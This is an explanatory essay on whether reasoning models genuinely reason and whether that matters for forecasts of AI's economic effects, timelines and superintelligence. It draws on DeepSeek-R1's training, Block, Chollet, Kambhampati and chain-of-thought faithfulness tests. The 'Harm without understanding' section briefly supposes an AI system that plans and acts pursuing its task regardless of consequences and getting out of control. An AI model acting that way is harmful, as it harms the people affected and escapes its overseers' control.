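# Whether AI Needs Genuine Reasoning to Have Large Effects

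## What the dispute is about

Language models are computer programs that continue text. Since 2024, companies have trained many of them to write out intermediate text before giving an answer. These systems, called reasoning models, now score highly on tests of mathematics, science and programming. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics on the first attempt, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. Researchers still disagree about whether these models reason or only match learned patterns to produce output that looks like reasoning and may well be correct.

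The dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means and partly about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do. Some forecasters take rising test scores as a sign that AI will soon transform the economy, speed up its own development and outstrip human ability. Critics answer that the scores come from imitation. If the critics are right, how much this matters depends on the forecast and on the definition of reasoning.

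### Language models and chains of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives the example of "The cat", to which the model adds "sat", so that "The cat sat" becomes the next input. In symbols, the model is a function

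p(xₜ | xₜ₋L, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the next token and L is the largest number of earlier tokens that the model can take in. The model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, fix these probabilities.

Developers first set the parameters by pretraining. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours that its author revised in October 2026, describes the procedure. Developers feed in text, have the network predict a missing piece, compare the prediction with the real text, and adjust the parameters in the direction that should raise accuracy. They repeat this over trillions of pieces of data. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not been specifically trained to solve problems.

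In 2022 researchers noticed that language models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer is now called a "chain of thought". One possible reason it helps is that every token already written is part of the input for the tokens that follow, so a model can use a partial result it has written down. How much of the improvement this explains is an open question. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) regard the improvement as beyond dispute but the reasons for it as much less clear. They prefer the term "intermediate tokens", which doesn't suggest thought.

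### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 without publishing its methods in full. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched many of o1's results in January 2025 and published its methods, so *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the usual source on how the training works.

The loop starts with a problem whose answer a simple program can check, such as a competition question with a numerical answer or a coding task with a set of test cases. The model produces 16 separate attempts at the problem, each with a chain of thought between one pair of tags and an answer between another. Then a verifier, meaning anything that checks an answer independently of the model, scores each attempt. For mathematics it compares the final number with the known answer; for code it compiles the program and runs the tests. An attempt earns reward for a correct answer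 and for the right format. The training software then turns each attempt's reward rᵢ into an "advantage",

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

and adjusts the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43 (ignoring the format reward). Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the problem contributes nothing. According to 80,000 Hours, this is why the method did not seem to work before 2023, because the models made too many mistakes along the way to reach right answers often enough.

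DeepSeek ran the loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems and a total of 512 attempts per step. The model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The chains of thought also grew much longer, although the researchers did not reward length.

Training does not check the reasoning steps. DeepSeek left them unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the same design as one with "no guarantees of trace correctness". DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For the released version, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered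 performance. The steps that are easiest for people to read are therefore not quite the ones that help the model most, but a slight loss does not show that the steps are meaningless. 80,000 Hours takes the more generous view that the process teaches models to build long chains of correct reasoning. The reward rule is compatible with either view. Correct steps are one way to reach correct answers, perhaps the most dependable, so training may favour them without requiring them.

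### Benchmarks, AGI and timelines

Researchers compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer but others mostly cannot, even with half an hour of access to Google. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on it in 2023, and o1 reached 70% in late 2024, about level with the experts. When the best systems answer nearly everything correctly, researchers call a benchmark saturated and can no longer use it to tell those systems apart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in September 2026, little more than a year after the benchmark's release.

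Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and 80,000 Hours uses a stricter one, a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, and a forecaster with "short timelines" expects it soon. 80,000 Hours, for example, sees a serious case for AGI by 2030 and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

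### Three senses of genuine reasoning

Dictionary-style definitions do not settle whether a reasoning model reasons. Most of the definitions Højer collected amount to thinking about something in a logical and systematic way, but Højer found that influential papers on language models rarely stick to any one definition. Højer argues that "reasoning" in those papers has come to mean the format of the output. Three meanings of the word are worth distinguishing.

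One sense of genuine reasoning is *valid steps*, meaning that the written steps follow logically from one another and produce the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues focus their criticism on this sense. They ask whether the prompt and intermediate text lead to the solution in some logical way, and set aside whether the text resembles human reasoning, which they consider hard to define.

Another is *transfer*, meaning that the method also works on unfamiliar problems, which differ from the training data in a way that defeats memorised solutions. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, observed that the systems of that time often learned shortcuts, statistical associations that gave right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons and failed elsewhere. Højer proposes a way to measure part of this. If a prompt is rewritten so that the logic stays the same, for example by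 changing the names of the people in it, a model that handles the logic should give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. Højer uses ε for the largest gap that such rewriting can produce between the two sets of probabilities, so a perfectly consistent system would have an ε of zero. Højer argues that training only fits the model to its data and never enforces a small ε, so any consistency is a by-product of regularities in the data. That describes pretraining better than it describes the reward loop, which selects for correct answers. The argument also covers only what training guarantees. A model may still have a small ε, and one has to measure it to find out.

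The last is *understanding*, which means that the system grasps what it is dealing with as a person does. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found it far from obvious that models that learn from large bodies of data could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why such models could not. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace questions of this type with a test of behaviour.

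An invented example shows that valid steps, transfer to new cases and understanding can occur separately. Two programs are told that today is Tuesday and asked what day it will be in 100 days. Program A writes that 100 is 14 times 7 with 2 left over, and that two days after Tuesday is Thursday. Every step is valid, but when asked the same question about an island with a ten-day week, the program still divides by seven and gets the wrong day. Its method doesn't transfer. Program B writes a row of dots and then "Thursday". For the island it writes another row of dots and gives the right day, and it can do this for a week of any length, so it transfers without valid written steps. Quanta Magazine reports a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots similarly worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Neither program needs to understand what a day is. A tired traveller understands what a Tuesday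 is, but makes a mistake in the division and has no method for the island.

Program B is the better choice for anyone drawing up next year's schedule for the island. Of the three senses, only transfer directly concerns future performance. Valid steps can matter indirectly, because a reader can check them and because a sound procedure is some reason to expect success on the next problem. Mitchell makes the related point in Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the system, including in subjects where nobody can easily verify the result.

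### Three claims of rising strength

The most modest forecast in dispute is that AI systems of the present kind can have large effects, for instance on science, employment or computer security. For this to happen, their output must be good enough on some tasks that matter, people must use it, and someone must be able to catch or tolerate the errors. Harmful uses require even less, since an attacker may not mind failing often. In the same essay, Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. It relies on statistical associations that nobody can state explicitly, and biologists use it without first settling whether it reasons.

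A stronger claim is that these systems shorten timelines, meaning they bring more capable AI sooner than it would otherwise come. For this to be true, their useful output must include work on AI research itself, they must speed up tasks that hold the research back, and faster research must yield better systems despite limits on chips, money and staff. 80,000 Hours thinks the connection is likely because AI does best at coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, which have much in common with AI research.

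The strongest claim is that gains on benchmarks point to superintelligence. An 80,000 Hours article describes a scenario in which AI tools help researchers enough to start a feedback loop, which fits three to five years of progress into less than one and takes AI from just short of AGI to far beyond it within months. This requires the loop to sustain itself, ability to spread from subjects where answers can be readily checked to subjects where they can't, and benchmark scores to keep tracking general ability up to and beyond the human level. The article also allows that AI may fail to master long, ill-defined work that is hard to verify, and so remain a tool. Mitchell recalls an old objection to this kind of extrapolation, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from his brother Stuart, that it is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

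Each claim adds premises to the one before, so it cannot be more probable than that one. To use invented figures, someone might give the large-effects claim a probability of 0.9, the extra premises about AI research 0.7 if that claim holds, and the extra premises about superintelligence 0.5 if both hold. The timelines claim then has a probability of 0.63 and the superintelligence claim about 0.32. Superintelligence might also come from a quite different technology, but that would not justify inferring it from today's benchmarks.

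None of these premises mentions understanding or valid steps. They do require transfer to unfamiliar problems, with a little needed for large effects, more for research on new AI systems, and a great deal for superintelligence. The critics therefore need to argue that a system without valid steps or without understanding will sooner or later fail on such problems. If that argument holds, the dispute over reasoning is a dispute about what AI will be able to do. Without it, everything that follows from the scores could still be true even if a critic is right about the mechanism.

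### McDermott's warning

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott was already criticizing programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". In the passage that Mitchell quotes, he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. A high score on a "reading comprehension" dataset soon leads to headlines about computers that read better than people.

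"Reasoning" invites the same mistake more easily than "UNDERSTAND" did, because the output now looks like reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, tags labeled "think" enclose the chain of thought, and the instructions tell the model to think the problem through "in the mind" before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that "thinking time" increased during training, and describes a point at which the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent as an "aha moment". Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" marks a change of internal state, whereas the only change in the model by the next step is one more token in the input. A speaker can also shift from using "reasoning" to mean steps that read well to using it to mean a method that will transfer, and then a mind that understands.

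McDermott's test also applies to the critics' vocabulary. "Pattern matching" is a label, and so is "approximate retrieval", Kambhampati's phrase in Quanta Magazine for his working hypothesis about what these models do. In neutral terms, the loop DeepSeek published makes texts that end in correct answers more probable. We can find out whether G0034 will give the right day on the island by asking it.

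## The view that only performance matters

Some researchers and users think people can study the effects of AI just by asking a system questions and checking its answers. They argue that an answer has the same consequences however the machine arrived at it, so people can forecast what these systems will do without first settling whether language models reason.

### From outputs to effects

The argument has two premises:

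- An AI system affects the world through its outputs, such as text, code or commands to other machines, when people or machines act on them.
- In the same circumstances, equally good outputs have equal effects, whatever process produced them.

It follows that an AI system's inner process makes no difference to its effects. Suppose a furniture company has two programs that translate its German assembly leaflets into English, and they produce identical translations. Even if only one program understands German, customers will get the same instructions and build the same wardrobes.

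The process can still matter in ways the premises leave out. A program that needs a week and a warehouse full of chips to produce each page will have fewer users than one that takes one second. An editor who believes a program is guessing will check its work more closely. But an outsider can measure the cost, the delay and the editor's habits without knowing whether the programs reason.

The word "equally" is more problematic. For work that a program has already done, the company can check the results. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 translated leaflets, drawn at random from the company's stock, and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about three in a thousand of its other leaflets contain a serious error.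 This calculation doesn't depend on how the program works, but it assumes that the other leaflets resemble the sample. If the company starts making pacemakers, the result won't apply to the pacemaker leaflets, and it would help to know whether the program has learned German or only the words used in leaflets about wardrobes.

The same point can be put in symbols. Let E stand for the effects, O for the outputs and M for the mechanism. The argument supports

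P(E | O, M) = P(E | O),

which means that once we know the outputs, the mechanism gives us no further information about the effects. It does not support

P(O_new | O_old, M) = P(O_new | O_old),

which would mean that we could ignore the mechanism when predicting outputs on new tasks from outputs on old ones. The argument therefore works for tasks on which somebody has observed the system's performance. For tasks that nobody has tried, it needs a further reason to expect good outputs, and forecasts about AI are largely about such tasks.

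### Turing, Dijkstra and the precedents

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes the usual arrangement. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, each in a separate room, for a fixed time such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Because the judge may ask about anything, the test partly covers tasks nobody has tried before.

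The result of a conversational test also depends on how easily the judge is fooled. Block, a philosopher, gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for keywords and chose a stock reply, so a sentence containing "father" might lead it to ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Anyone who deliberately probed the program soon saw through it, but Block thought a more complex program with no more intelligence might fool almost any judge.

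Computer scientists often quote Edsger Dijkstra in support of judging machines by what they do. In *The threats to computing science*, Dijkstra (1984) called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Whether a submarine swims depends on how we use the verb, and a navy does not need to decide. But Dijkstra was not defending AI. He counted Turing's question among the confusions that the founders of computing had left to the field, and he spent much of the talk attacking the belief that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper. His remark also does not make mechanisms unimportant. Naval engineers can estimate how deep a submarine can safely go before anyone takes it there because they know how its hull bears pressure.

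In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves. Two researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine about AI reasoning brought up this match, in which brute-force search achieved what people had found hard to imagine. Kasparov lost whether or not the search counted as thinking, and AlphaFold's usefulness to biologists similarly doesn't depend on whether it thinks.

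Both systems had a narrow job, and people could measure how well they did it. Deep Blue's victory was no reason to expect it to negotiate a contract, but someone who saw only its moves and took them for the work of a general intelligence might have expected that. Anyone who knew the machine relied on search would not have made the mistake. Knowing the mechanism helped a good deal in forecasting what the machine could do next, even though it made no difference to the result of the match.

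### The view today

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, holds a modest version of this view. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) says he cares whether language models have useful applications today, once people understand their limitations, and not whether they are the road to AGI. He already found the models useful, and even more interesting when combined with tools. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, replied that he can accept that they have some uses and still dispute claims that AGI is imminent. The two positions are compatible, because Willison is describing effects he has observed, while Marcus is disputing a forecast.

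Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to explain away AI models' successes. His stated aim is faster scientific research. Bubeck also believes that the models reason as people do, so his position does not depend on the view that only performance matters, and he works for a company that sells them. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory has published findings critical of reasoning models, told the magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever anyone calls it. To be reliable, a system must also work in cases that nobody has tested yet.

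Forecasters can also use outputs alone to argue that reasoning models shorten timelines. A company can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, use a verifier to discard the wrong solutions, and train the next model on the right ones. If that model solves harder problems, its solutions can be used as training data too. Longer chains of thought also raise accuracy, although each equal gain requires multiplying the computation. 80,000 Hours argues that programming skill should also help with AI research.

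This argument depends on having a verifier to check the model's answers, but not on the model understanding mathematics. Climate scientists can't quickly check a forecast for 2080, and they may disagree about which methods to use, so there is no large supply of marked answers to train on. A long record of solved mathematics problems is weak evidence of how well a model would do that kind of work. The argument is therefore stronger for subjects where answers can be checked quickly, and it applies to other subjects only if skill carries over to them.

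### Judging the whole system

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, adds that people often judge the wrong thing. Chan's *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) responds to critics who drew sweeping conclusions from a study by Apple researchers, in which reasoning models failed on large versions of simple puzzles. One critic, Marcus, wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that he was not interested in an "AGI" that can't do arithmetic.

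Chan replies that a language model with a code interpreter can do arithmetic. People generally use the model inside a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts, and Chan sees no reason to judge the model without it. One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, takes 32,767 moves to solve with 15 discs. Chan concedes that no model of the time could write out all the moves in the format the researchers required, but the same models could write a short program that produces them in less than a second.

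This seems right for effects, because a customer receives the output of the whole system. Subbarao Kambhampati, who doubts that the models reason, agrees that the harness, ordinary software that guides and checks their output, is one straightforward reason the best systems work. But a harness helps only when a suitable tool exists and the model uses it, and success with a tool on one problem does not guarantee that a tool will exist for the next.

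Chan also rejects the assumption that a system either reasons or merely memorises. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and anyone with limited time relies on rules of thumb that have worked before. He describes much of his own thinking as pattern matching. For him, the important question is how well a system's rules of thumb transfer to the tasks people care about. His position is therefore more complex than the bare argument from outputs to effects, which does not specify which tasks matter.

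Chan accepts that the current approach might reach a dead end. In mid-2025 the models did worse on very long inputs, small changes in wording could alter their answers, and they misreported sources so often that he had to check their citations. He thought these faults were shrinking, but that they would be good grounds for pessimism if they persisted. The computing power used for training also cannot keep growing exponentially for very long. Anyone can follow these trends from outside, without a theory of reasoning.

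Chan asks critics who say models have a fundamental limit to explain why it has not stopped models from writing working code, and why researchers will not find a way around it. That is fair, but anyone who predicts that models will succeed at untried tasks should also explain why, and past success is a good reason only when the new tasks resemble the old ones.

### Imitation as a kind of reasoning

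Other defenders of the models go further and argue that the models do reason. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. On this definition, behaviour is enough. A reasoning model writes down a step, builds the next one on it, sometimes detects an error and changes course, and may finish with information it did not have at the start. Kempt and Lavie call this "simulated reasoning" and regard it as a subset of the reasoning that people do. They argue that people also learn to reason by copying others and often apply rules whose basis they don't fully understand.

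Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it simulates. Simulating an addition gives a real sum, even though no real water comes from simulating a flood. Kempt and Lavie in effect treat reasoning like addition. This is persuasive for a calculation or a proof, where people usually want the finished product.

It is less clear that the models succeed because they imitate human steps. Kempt and Lavie themselves cite the experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought, as a sign that the computation may be unlike a person's. In that case the model found the answer without imitating any visible human reasoning. They also describe training in which people rank solutions for logical coherence, but DeepSeek's published training loop did not check the steps.

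Kempt and Lavie admit that the models lack common sense and grounding, which is a connection between words and experience of the things they refer to. They also admit that misleading inputs easily cause mistakes, and that one wrong step can ruin all the reasoning after it. They conclude that some reasoning takes great effort or is impossible without understanding. Someone who accepts their definition still has to find out which tasks will expose these weaknesses, so the definition does little to improve a forecast.

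### Block's lookup table

Block objects to Turing that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He does not require that processing to resemble ours, but he denies that every possible mechanism would qualify. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, and psychologists then discovered that their minds worked quite differently from ours, Block would still call them intelligent.

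Block's counterexample is a machine that holds typed conversations of up to, say, an hour. Its builders have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine always answers sensibly, but it only looks up its answers, so Block concludes that it has no intelligence. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this.

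The objection does not weaken the argument about effects, because Block assumes that the outputs are just as good. If the judge asks the machine how to treat a burn, the advice will work. But a good record may imply little about later performance. If the builders delete every conversation except those that testers have already tried, the machine keeps its perfect record but fails as soon as someone types something new.

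Could a language model be a table of this kind? *The mind as computer*, a set of lecture notes, includes the objection that Block's table would have to be larger than the universe. Block's reply is that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. For machines that companies actually build, size does matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts that are 50 tokens long is

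50,000⁵⁰ = 5⁵⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 10²³⁵,

while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of these prompts are gibberish, so the figure exaggerates the problem. But if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would still be 10⁵⁰ sensible prompts, and with three there would be about 7 × 10²³. Ten trillion tokens of training data contain at most about 10¹³ different 50-token sequences, which could cover every sensible prompt only if, on average, fewer than two tokens could follow at each point. A model that responds sensibly to a wide range of new prompts must therefore generalise to some extent, by treating them like prompts in its training data.

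This rules out a literal table, but it does not prove that the model reasons in any of the three senses. ELIZA could respond to an endless variety of sentences with 200 lines of code, because one rule covered every sentence with "father" in it. The program that always divides by seven can handle any number of days, but it gives wrong answers if a week has ten days. A model might likewise cope with new names, numbers and wording but fail when the structure of the problem changes. People also ask many similar questions, so a model can satisfy most users with modest generalisation.

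Networks can learn more than surface rules, at least in simple cases. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues published a study of a tiny network trained to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as the days of the week wrap round at seven. The network soon got the sums in its training data right but failed on others, much as a lookup table would. After much more training, it fairly suddenly began to get the other sums right too. The researchers examined its parameters and found that it had turned addition into rotation around a circle, a method that works for every pair of numbers in the task. So a network trained to predict answers can learn a way to work them out instead of just memorising them. But this method was tied to the number 113 and could not handle a cycle of a different length, which shows that a network can learn a method that does not transfer even to a similar task.

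### Harm without understanding

The argument that a system's effects depend on its outputs applies equally to harm. If a program writes a fraudulent message that convinces someone to send money, the victim loses the money whether or not the program understands what money is. Kempt and Lavie similarly argue that an AI system that forms plans and carries them out could get out of control without malice or a hidden agenda, simply by pursuing its task regardless of the consequences. They also worry about the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine words without understanding them. People who take this to mean that the models can do little may be more vulnerable to the risks and less inclined to demand regulation.

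Poor reasoning can cause harm if people rely on it. Marcus would not want to entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to a system that can't do arithmetic. A program that misjudges the load on a power grid is dangerous because it performs badly. Someone can therefore doubt that AI systems reason and still expect them to do serious damage.

*General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, presents the case that a lack of reasoning would reduce the danger. If language models cannot do certain kinds of reasoning, and neither greater scale nor the software around them makes up for it, then dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. Present systems could still cause harm, because not all harms require the same abilities.

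Suppose a fraudulent message succeeds 1% of the time. Someone who sends 300 of them has about a 95% chance of at least one success, since the chance that all of them fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Now suppose an AI system attempts a 300-step plan in which every step must succeed, and it gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that the whole plan works is also about 5%, by the same calculation. Both results assume that the attempts or steps are independent, and the second also assumes that the system cannot repair its mistakes. A system that could recognise and correct errors in unfamiliar circumstances would do much better on the long plan, but the fraudster has less need for that ability because one success in 300 attempts is enough.

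## The view that the mechanism sets the limits

Critics can accept that equal outputs have equal effects and still think the mechanism matters for tasks that nobody has tried yet. They argue that any method of getting answers works under some conditions and fails under others, so someone who knows the method can predict where it will fail.

A well-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that impressed Berlin audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong, so he couldn't reliably give people answers they didn't already have.

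Pfungst needed a new kind of question to find this out. The odds that the horse calculates rather than watches, given his record, are

P(calculates | record) / P(watches | record) = [P(record | calculates) / P(record | watches)] × [P(calculates) / P(watches)].

When the questioner knows the answer, a horse that calculates and one that watches the questioner will both answer correctly. The first fraction on the right is then about 1, so the odds stay the same whether Hans answers ten questions or ten thousand. If the questioner doesn't know the answer, a calculating horse might be wrong 10% of the time and a watching horse 90%. A single wrong answer would then divide the odds that Hans calculates by nine.

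Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Mitchell, uses the horse Clever Hans as a cautionary tale. Mitchell worries that reasoning models may also be right for the wrong reasons. A high benchmark score has the same weakness as Hans's record if the training data contain questions much like those on the test, and a model that depends on them might fail on questions nobody knows the answer to.

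### Chollet on skill and intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence, which AI researchers often measure as one thing. Chollet defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. By this definition, if two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same practice at an unfamiliar game, the more intelligent one ends up playing better.

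Chollet's formula averages over a chosen range of tasks. Each task contributes a term that grows with

GD / (P + E),

where P is the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, E is the relevant information it gets from practice, and GD is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how little that practice prepares it for the test. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 further units of practice and the other needs 990. For the same GD, the quick learner's term is GD/20 and the slow learner's is GD/1000, so the quick learner scores fifty times higher, although anyone who merely watched them play would rate them equal.

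Developers can therefore increase a program's skill without making it more intelligent. They can write the solution into the program, in which case, Chollet says, the only intelligence is the engineer's. They can also add training data. Chollet imagines a table that pairs situations with suitable actions. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action paired with it. This is a little more flexible than Block's conversation machine, which needs an exact match. With enough entries, the program could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Each new entry improves its play, but it never gets better at handling situations unlike those in the table.

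OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years when it beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. A person who could beat champions would have adapted to the new strategies. Chollet argues that we can safely infer general ability from skill in people, because nobody is born knowing chess, and anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A program may have acquired its skill without such an ability.

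Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when people want only the specified task done, so the furniture company can keep counting errors in its leaflets. It needs another measure if it wants a system that can handle events its developers did not foresee. Chollet calls success on new cases of a familiar kind "local generalisation", for example sorting new photographs of cats and dogs. A robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen has "broad generalisation". People show "extreme generalisation" when they take on tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before. In 2019 Chollet placed the neural networks of the time at the local end of this range, but allowed that later ones might do better.

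Skill that developers produce with large amounts of training data can change the world as much as any other skill. The way a system acquires skill matters to a forecast when the training required becomes impractical. Chollet mentions a driving system for which 30 million training situations were not enough. Competition mathematics is easier to train for, because a verifier can mark as many attempts as a company can afford to run. The hardest skills to train would be those with hardly any examples, such as inventing a new way to build AI. The reliance on training data is therefore a stronger objection to the forecast of superintelligence than to the forecast of large effects.

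Chollet's benchmark for intelligence, ARC, consists of visual puzzles that he designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The paper also points out that Chollet compares systems by how much data they need, not by the best performance they can reach. A slow learner with a huge supply of data could do badly by this standard and still outperform every human biologist at predicting protein structures. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful to researchers who want flexible machines, not that it is the one true definition.

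### Approximate retrieval

Chollet's definition leaves open what a reasoning model does when it answers a question. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati, who has a background in planning algorithms, hypothesizes that it performs "approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record that matches the request, while the model combines pieces into a plausible result that resembles many examples in its training data without copying any one of them. Kambhampati places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

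Kambhampati suggests that the intermediate tokens in a chain of thought, once added to the input, make the right answer a more probable continuation. Similarly, people trying to remember a name sometimes mumble related words until it comes to them, and it hardly matters which words they use. Many of the tokens look like human working because the training data contain so much of it. Kambhampati adds that describing how to solve a problem is harder than guessing the solution, at least for a system that learned by predicting text, so he finds it implausible that the model does the harder task first.

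Reasoning models have improved most at mathematics and programming, where a verifier can mark the attempts. The hypothesis explains this pattern, but we would also expect it if the training had taught models to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the training as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters. Kambhampati also says that each model has an "inference horizon", a number of steps beyond which it fails because its training has not prepared it to go further. This makes his account easier to test. Newer models seem to have longer horizons, though the gains are uneven. Even a collapse on long problems would not confirm his account, because a model that had learned the right procedure but made occasional slips would also fail if the procedure was long enough. Researchers would have to look at the kinds of errors a model makes as well as the length of the problems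 it fails on.

Shao and Cheng (2025) argue in *CoT is Not True Reasoning* that telling a model to think step by step only constrains it to imitate the form of reasoning. They say a model might add three-digit numbers by copying how people carry digits, but they expect it to fail with a radically different system of symbols because it cannot work out the rules for itself. They ran no experiments and label their comparison of imitation with true reasoning "hypothetical", so their claims are best read as predictions.

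Philosophers have made a similar case about explanations. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may guess that it has rained and, if careful, will check whether the neighbour's sprinkler was on. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models produce the guess from learned associations and never check it. This fairly describes many invented citations. It applies less well to a model run with a verifier, and the paper makes an exception for models augmented by other systems.

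Floridi and colleagues also rest part of their case on chance, since the software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. This part is weaker, because the random choice comes after the model has computed the probabilities and isn't evidence of how simple or complicated that computation was. They themselves describe a man who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to his coworkers but not to anyone who saw the coin. A process that is random at one level of description may follow strict rules at another.

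### Mistakes in the chain of thought

If the written steps produce the answer, changing them should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a large model (175 billion parameters) that predates today's reasoning models. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most between three and six sentences long. Another model then rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, sometimes early in the chain and sometimes late. The original model continued from the altered sentence and chose an answer.

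One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written steps, it then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked a wrong answer. In this case the written steps affected the result.

A mistake in the chain of thought changed the model's answer about 52% of the time on algebra problems, 31% on logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination and 7% on easy school science, averaged over the places where the mistake could fall. The model scored 28% on the algebra without a chain of thought and 43% with one, and it scored 96% on the easy science either way. It seems to have relied on the steps most where it could not do well without them. But on the logic questions, the chain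 of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point, even though mistakes in it changed almost a third of the answers.

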